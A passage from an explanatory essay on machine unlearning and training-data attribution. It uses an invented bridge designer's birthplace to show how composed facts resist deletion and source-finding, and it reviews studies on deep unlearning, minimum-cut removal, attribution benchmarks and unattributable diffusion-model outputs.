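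Retraining without the chosen documents is usually too expensive, so researchers have developed unlearning methods, which alter a trained model to remove particular information. These methods usually target a fact directly. If they suppress only the statement that the bridge's designer was born in Tavik, both hops remain in the model, and anyone can still retrieve them by asking about each one separately.

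In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) tested whether existing methods could remove a fact and also prevent its deduction from other facts, which they call deep unlearning. They fine-tuned four language models on facts about invented families with realistic names, birth years, birthplaces and jobs, then tried to remove 55 facts one at a time, five for each of 11 family relationships. They used logical rules to check whether each target could still be deduced from the facts that the model retained. Blocking every deduction of one fact could require removing more than ten others.

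They measured success by recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of facts in a minimal set to be removed that the model has lost. Several such sets can exist, so recall is based on the one the method came closest to removing completely. Accuracy is the share of the remaining facts that the model retains. The table gives each method's average accuracy at settings strong enough for a recall of at least 0.8.

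| Unlearning method | GPT2-XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Task vector | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the target fact. Negative preference optimization lowers the fact's probability while limiting how far the model moves from the original. The task vector method overtrains the model on the fact, then subtracts the resulting parameter change. Who's Harry Potter also uses an overtrained model but adjusts the output probabilities instead of the parameters.

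Even in the best result, 0.77, removing one fact so that it could no longer be deduced also removed almost a quarter of the others. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much damage, so the loss came from blocking the deductions. The model lost more of the other family relationships than of the birthplaces and jobs, probably because those relationships resembled the targets. A later version of the study adds real-world facts with one-step deductions and also finds that methods either leave the target deducible or remove too much.

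Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, extend the test to less rigid inferences. In their example, a model that has "forgotten" that Mount Fuji is a volcano still retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. They record the model's confidence in each related fact and use another language model to judge whether the target follows. Meteorites also form craters, so this inference is only probable, and the facts someone would have to remove to block it are less clear than in a family tree.

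Both studies test what someone could deduce from the model's remaining knowledge. The model itself may fail to make the deduction, as Llama did with the invented couples when it answered directly. That failure doesn't protect privacy, because the person asking can combine the hops. A developer who only wants the model to stop giving the composed answer might be able to remove less, though a chain of thought could bring the answer back.

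### Choosing the cheapest cut

If a fact follows from others in several ways, an unlearning method has to break every one. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, use the Harry Potter characters Ron and Ginny Weasley, whose parents are Arthur and Molly. Someone can infer that Ron and Ginny are siblings through either parent. Considering only these two routes, the provenance is

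(Arthur–Ron)(Arthur–Ginny) + (Molly–Ron)(Molly–Ginny),

where each bracket is one fact about a parent and a child. Removing one fact from each product is enough, which leaves four choices. If the model also knows that Arthur and Molly are married, someone might reconstruct a missing parent from the other one, so the list of routes would have to be longer.

The method first searches the model for routes to the target by querying it about related people and looking for names in its internal activity that its written answers omit. A language model then checks whether the facts on each route support the target. Finally, the method finds the minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every route found. Each fact's weight is the model's confidence in it. If a model were 90 per cent confident that Osk designed the bridge and 60 per cent confident of her birthplace,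 the method would remove the birthplace. Confidence is a crude weight, however, because it doesn't show how many other answers depend on a fact.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 100 Harry Potter facts with unusually many supporting routes, about 30 each on average. They compared removing the targets alone, with every supporting fact found, and with the minimum cut. The table shows their results for gradient ascent. The forgetting score measures how much the routes to the targets have weakened, up to a maximum of 1. The next two columns show the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same and the score on a general reasoning test.

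| Model and facts removed | Forgetting | Nearby facts | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, all supporting facts | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |
| Gemma4-31B, targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| Gemma4-31B, all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemma4-31B, minimum cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |

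The perfect forgetting score for Gemma came with severe damage elsewhere. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely fell, from 0.760 to 0.738, but none of its answers about nearby facts stayed the same and it scored 0 on the reasoning test. The minimum cut avoided this collapse but left many routes partly intact. For Qwen, it achieved most of the forgetting with slightly less damage to nearby facts. Removing the targets alone scored 0.799 on Qwen, which is surprising because that procedure doesn't aim at the supporting facts. Perhaps the damage spread to related facts, or some targets supported one another. When the experimenters trained only a small set of added parameters, removing the targets alone scored just 0.109, compared with 0.789 for the minimum cut.

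A cut can break only the routes the search has found. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid routes, while a search of a reference graph built from the novels found 2,794. On Qwen, the average forgetting score across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suspect the search missed more of the routes to the additional targets.

It is also unclear which losses count as damage. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) criticises existing tests for missing knowledge that resurfaces under indirect questions and for checking too little of what a model should keep. It treats every fact unconnected with the target as something to keep. Osk's birthplace is a true and harmless fact, but it is also half of the composed fact, so someone has to decide whether losing it counts as success or damage.

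### The missing query

A database engine runs a written query, so it can produce the provenance formula along with the answer. A language model instead learns how to combine documents from its training data, including enabling data that states neither hop. Removing documents can therefore change how the model combines the rest, whereas deleting rows from a database does not change the query.

Even for databases, part of the provenance depends on how someone wrote the query. Cheney and colleagues compare two queries that always return the same results, though one searches the same table a second time unnecessarily. One answer has the provenance t under the simpler query and t² + t·t′ under the other. Where-provenance can change too. If the result about the bridge also included Osk's name, the database could copy it from either table, since the join requires the two names to match.

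However, queries that always return the same results share the same minimal sufficient sets. This matters for language models because retraining shows only which documents lead to which answers. With five documents and an answer scored as 0 or 1, 32 averaged retraining results would be enough to find all six pairs, but they would not show whether the model took the word "Tavik" from B1 or B2, or whether it looked up Osk before the city.

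The formula's sums and products also work only if adding data never removes an answer. If a sixth document wrongly says that Osk was born in another city, the database returns both cities, and the provenance of "Tavik" stays the same. A language model that gives one answer may switch to the wrong city. Whether {A1, B1} is still sufficient then depends on which other documents are present, and sums and products alone cannot express that.

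## When asking for the source has an answer

People who ask for the source of an answer may want to know which document states it, which document's removal would change it, where its words came from, or how to divide the credit for it. For the year the Halden Bridge opened, the answer to all four questions is document C. It states the year, the model loses the answer without it, it contains the number 1931, and it gets all the credit. For the birthplace of the bridge's designer, the four questions have different answers, which also depend on how many copies of the documents are in the training data.

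| | C, for the year | One A, one B | One A, two Bs | Three As, two Bs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the answer | C | none | none | none |
| Removal changes the answer | C | A, B | A | none |
| Contains the answer's word | C | B | B1, B2 | B1, B2 |
| Shapley value | 1 | ½ each | A ⅔, each B ⅙ | each A 2/15, each B 3/10 |

With one A and two Bs, someone who removes documents one at a time finds that only A matters, while someone who searches for "Tavik" finds only B1 and B2. Each has found a source in some sense, but their results have no document in common.

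### Conditions for a single answer

Anyone can find out which documents state a claim by reading them, without knowing anything about the model. If exactly one document does, the question has a single answer. For a composed fact, the question never has an answer, because by definition no training document states it.

Removing a document changes the model's answer only if every set of documents sufficient for that answer includes it. Otherwise, the model can still answer from a set that lacks it. The question of source therefore has a single answer when the minimal sufficient sets share exactly one document. If each document states one hop, this happens when exactly one hop is stated in only one document. In the following examples, A documents state one hop and B documents state the other. With one A and two Bs, the sets {A, B1} and {A, B2} share only A, so A is the single answer. With one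 of each, the only set contains both documents, so there are two answers. With three As and two Bs, the six pairs have no document in common, so there is no answer.

In a database, the word "Tavik" has a single origin if only one row gives the birthplace. In a language model it may not, even if the training data contains only one copy of B, because the model might have learned the town's name from a railway timetable and used B only to connect it with Osk. Some answers have no origin in this sense. For example, if another document says that Osk was born in 1890, a model can work out that she turned 41 in the year the bridge opened, even if that number appears nowhere in the documents about her.

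Shares depend on an agreed rule unless each document's effect stays the same whatever else is in the training set. In that case, any weighted average of a document's effects gives the same number. If the answer scores 0 without the documents and 1 with them, each of these constant effects must be 0 or 1, and together they must add up to 1. So one document, like C, is both necessary and sufficient for the answer, and the others have no effect.

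### Supporting an answer and contributing to it

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes documents that support an answer from documents that helped produce it. Corroborative attribution compares the answer with the text of a document, which need not be in the training data. If another model gave the same answer, the same documents would support it. Contributive attribution compares the model with one trained on the same data minus the document, so it applies only to training documents and its results can differ between models.

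Whether a document corroborates "Tavik" depends on which of three common standards is used. Exact match only requires the document to contain the answer's words, so B passes, although nobody could confirm the designer's birthplace from B alone. Valid paraphrase requires the document to make the same claim in other words, and textual entailment requires the claim to follow from the document. A and B each fail both. An obituary that gave the two hops in separate sentences would pass textual entailment, even though no sentence in it paraphrases the answer.

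A and B together entail the answer, but Worledge and colleagues define an attribution as a pair of one piece of the answer and one source. They recognise that some claims need several sources, and they allow researchers to split a sentence into clauses and find a source for each. The bare answer "Tavik" can't be split this way, but the method works when the model writes out its reasoning, because A supports the statement that Osk designed the bridge and B supports the statement that she was born in Tavik.

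Existing methods usually measure a document's contribution by the change in the loss. Worledge and colleagues suggest checking instead whether the meaning of the answer changes. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A document contributes if, without it, the model would say "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if it would say "3,475,000 metres". When documents are redundant, the two measures can give different results. Removing A1 might make "Tavik" slightly less probable without changing the model's answer, so A1 would contribute only by the first measure.

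According to Worledge and colleagues, fact-checkers need corroboration, while compensating authors and complying with deletion requests under European privacy law require contributive attribution. For deletion, they suggest that an empty list of contributing documents can imply that the deleted data no longer has any influence. They warn that the list must be complete, but even a complete list fails when the training data contains copies. With three copies of A and two of B, removing any one document doesn't change the answer, so the list is empty even when nothing has been deleted.

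### Letting the purpose choose the question

Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, argue that only practical goals can define a technical solution for attribution. They propose that creators, users and companies negotiate each case by identifying who is involved and how people will use the model, agreeing on what attribution should achieve, and then specifying what needs a source and how to find it. A newsworthy claim needs a source, unlike "grass is green". Programmers may care about a borrowed algorithm, and novelists may care about a borrowed plot.

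Knowing why someone wants the source of "Tavik" removes much of the ambiguity. A reader who wants to check the answer needs one copy of A, one copy of B and the inference that joins them. Someone who wants to remove the answer from the model needs a list of every copy of A or every copy of B. An editor worried about plagiarism needs documents with similar wording, and there may be none. Owners sharing a payment need a rule for dividing it.

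When many documents qualify, Wührl and colleagues suggest putting the oldest first, so that nobody gains credit by publishing copies. Applying this rule to each hop separately selects one A and one B, but applying it to all five documents at once could fill the top places with three old copies of A and leave out the birthplace.

The parties can also negotiate the shares. Wührl and colleagues describe a deal between ProRata, which runs an AI "answer engine", and an organisation that represents 99 per cent of the Danish news industry. The financial details are not public, but on its website ProRata offers content partners half of its revenue. That share looks like a business term rather than a measured causal effect.

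### Tests in which one document states the answer

Researchers often test attribution methods on facts that some document states. Worledge and colleagues point out that fact tracing, a common test, mixes the two kinds of attribution, because it looks for documents that support a fact using methods meant to find documents that contributed to the model's output.

*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) introduces a benchmark of this kind, FakeWiki, built from 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. The researchers trained nine finished open models a little further on the articles and on rewritten versions of them. Some versions were paraphrases, and others hid the same facts in an article on an unrelated topic. The researchers then asked the models five questions about each article, all written to rely solely on that article. They also wrote decoys that kept an article's topic and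 most of its wording but left out the facts needed to answer the questions.

An attribution method takes the model's answer, and sometimes the question, and ranks all the documents. It succeeds if the top ten include the original article or any version that keeps its facts. The best of eleven text-search methods, chosen separately for each model and type of question, succeeded 37 per cent of the time on average. A ranker that Li and colleagues trained for the task averaged 52 per cent, and 77 per cent on plainly worded questions.

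These figures measure how well a method finds a document that states the answer, even when the wording offers little help. They don't show that the document caused the answer, because the experiment did not remove articles and retrain the models. Removing the original article might well have changed nothing, since the models had also trained on its paraphrases. Li and colleagues warn that a high rank is not definitive proof of causation.

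For a composed fact, no document would count as correct under FakeWiki's scoring, so every method would fail. If researchers accepted any document that states a hop, a method could get full marks by finding B and missing A. A fair test would require at least one document for each hop, which is harder. A method that found each hop independently 77 per cent of the time would find both only about 60 per cent of the time, and one that found each hop 52 per cent of the time would find both only 27 per cent.

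FakeWiki includes "indirect" questions, which hide the original question in, for example, a riddle or a short story. Li and colleagues call these indirect or multi-hop prompts, and their ranker succeeded on only 18 per cent of them. But a single article still states each answer. The extra steps are in understanding the question, so the low score doesn't measure how well the ranker finds the sources of composed facts.

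### Images that no single removal changes

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, studied how often a single piece of training data affects an image generated by a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing random noise. They call an image unattributable if there is no single unit of training data whose removal would change it. A unit can be one image, all the images of one person or all the works of one artist.

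To avoid retraining a model for every removal, Dai and Gifford built ensembles in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) that average the outputs of several diffusion models, each trained on a different part of the data. To leave out an artist, they switch off every model that trained on that artist's work, then generate the image again from the same random noise. Each unit of data, such as one artist's work, goes into the same number of models but in a different combination, so when one unit's models are switched off, every other unit still has at least one model that trained on it. A small ensemble can handle many units. Most of theirs had 22 models, which allow 705,432 combinations if each unit goes into half of them.

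For each generated image, they measured the counterfactual radius, the largest change that any single removal caused. They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. The average radius shrank as the training set grew, whether they compared pixels or content. A fitted power law explained 85 per cent of the variation for pixels and 59 per cent for content.

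The effect of removing all images of a person or all works by an artist also shrank as the training set grew. An ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks produced an image whose closest match was a painting that may be by Robert Campin, and leaving out all of Campin's work changed the image significantly. With 50,000 artworks, the closest match to one image was a view of Castel Gandolfo by Thomas Jones, but leaving out all of Jones's work hardly changed the image.

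Dai and Gifford checked whether their method had produced the result. They trained 1,282 ordinary models on small sets of handwritten digits, with and without each image, and the radius again fell when they increased the set from 256 to 1,024 images. It also fell when they divided the data into 96 units, so that each removal took about 1 per cent of the data at every size. The smaller share removed from a larger collection therefore cannot be the only reason removals mattered less. The radius also fell when each image appeared equally often in training, when the models responded to text prompts or class labels, and under two other measures of similarity.

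They also looked for images with a radius of exactly zero. Small random differences make this practically impossible with continuous values, so they trained an ensemble on digits with only black and white pixels. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 stayed identical under every single removal.

### Whether the whole collection can be responsible

In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai argues that if removing a piece of data leaves the output unchanged, that piece did not affect the output. If this is true of every piece, he says, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them. MIT makes the stronger claim that the connection between the data and the output has disappeared.

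The five documents about Osk show the limits of this argument. The answer "Tavik" has a counterfactual radius of zero because the model would still give it if any one of the documents were removed, even though the answer depends on them together. A radius of zero also does not show that A1 had no effect during training, since the model may have learned the hop from A1 and not needed A2.

Dai and Gifford (2024) illustrate the same point with images. They treated each class of image, such as all pictures of one digit, as a single unit. When they left out a class, the ensembles generated it less often, and retrained models showed a similar decline. *GUDA*, a newer method for diffusion models, estimates the effect of leaving out a group, such as an artistic style, by training the finished model a little further instead of retraining it from scratch.

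The published study makes a narrower claim than MIT's summary. Dai and Gifford define attribution as finding one unit responsible for an image, and by that definition a radius of zero does show that an image can't be attributed. They say their findings don't rule out attribution to larger groups, and they suspect that redundancy explains the results. In 2024 they also listed as a limitation that they hadn't removed units jointly. They note that treating the whole training set as one unit would make every image attributable, and ask whether a useful grouping exists between that extreme and a single artist.

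The tests on whole artists still matter in practice. If a painter's ten similar pictures could each replace the others, removing them one at a time would hide the painter's influence, but removing all ten together would not. An artist can therefore get a meaningful answer when they ask whether an image would exist without their work. In a large collection, it often would.

The legal conclusion is less secure. Dai and Gifford suggest that unattributability seems to refute access to the original work, a key element in proving copyright infringement. But suppose several people upload photographs of the same painting, and researchers treat each uploader as a separate unit. The model could copy the painting closely, yet removing any one uploader's photographs would not prevent this, so the radius would be near zero. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that large models can still produce near-identical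 copies of training images, at a rate of about one in a million, and that removing duplicates from the training data might make outputs more attributable. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that courts will need other methods for assessing copying.

All these experiments used image models, and MIT says it is still an open question whether the same holds for large language models. Dai and Gifford think it likely that other kinds of model behave similarly, because the redundancy is in the data, not the model. That is plausible for facts that many documents repeat. But adding unrelated documents would not replace the only page that names the bridge's designer. If the model still learned the fact, removing that page should still make it lose the answer. For a composed fact, a larger collection makes removals less important only if it contains more documents that state each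 hop. Worledge and colleagues also cite earlier estimates in which a few documents accounted for most of the total influence on a language model's output.

### Enabling data as a cause or a background condition

The model also needs a body of enabling data, E, to combine the hops. By the but-for test, E is as much a cause as A or B, but most people would call A and B the sources and treat E as background.

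Which explanation is right depends on the comparison, as it did for the two farmers and the yellow shanks. If two models both trained on E but only one answers "Tavik", A and B can explain the difference. E can explain it if both models trained on A and B. Balesni and colleagues made the second kind of comparison when they left out the examples of step-by-step answers, so calling those examples mere background would miss the point of that experiment.

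A and B do differ from E in what happens when we change the documents' contents instead of removing them. If B had given Osk's birthplace as Rellin, the model would have answered "Rellin". If the practice examples in E had been about other people and towns, it would still have answered "Tavik". E determines whether the model can combine A and B, but the answer it gives depends on what A and B say. This is a good reason to reserve the word "source" for A and B, but it doesn't show that the owners of E deserve less money.

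The distinction is less clear when one example plays both roles, like the one about the old mill, which could also reveal where Osk was born. Enabling data is also easy to overlook when removing examples one at a time, because it usually consists of many interchangeable examples. One of Wührl and colleagues' criteria avoids the issue by requiring acknowledgement for any use of a work in developing a model. The owners of E would qualify whether or not anyone called their data a cause.

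Even the effect of removing a stated hop depends on what replaces it. In one of their 2024 retraining experiments, Dai and Gifford replaced each omitted image with a black one, which kept the rest of the training unchanged. If a blank page replaced document A, the model would not know who designed the bridge. If the replacement credited the bridge to another architect born in Tavik, the answer would stay the same.
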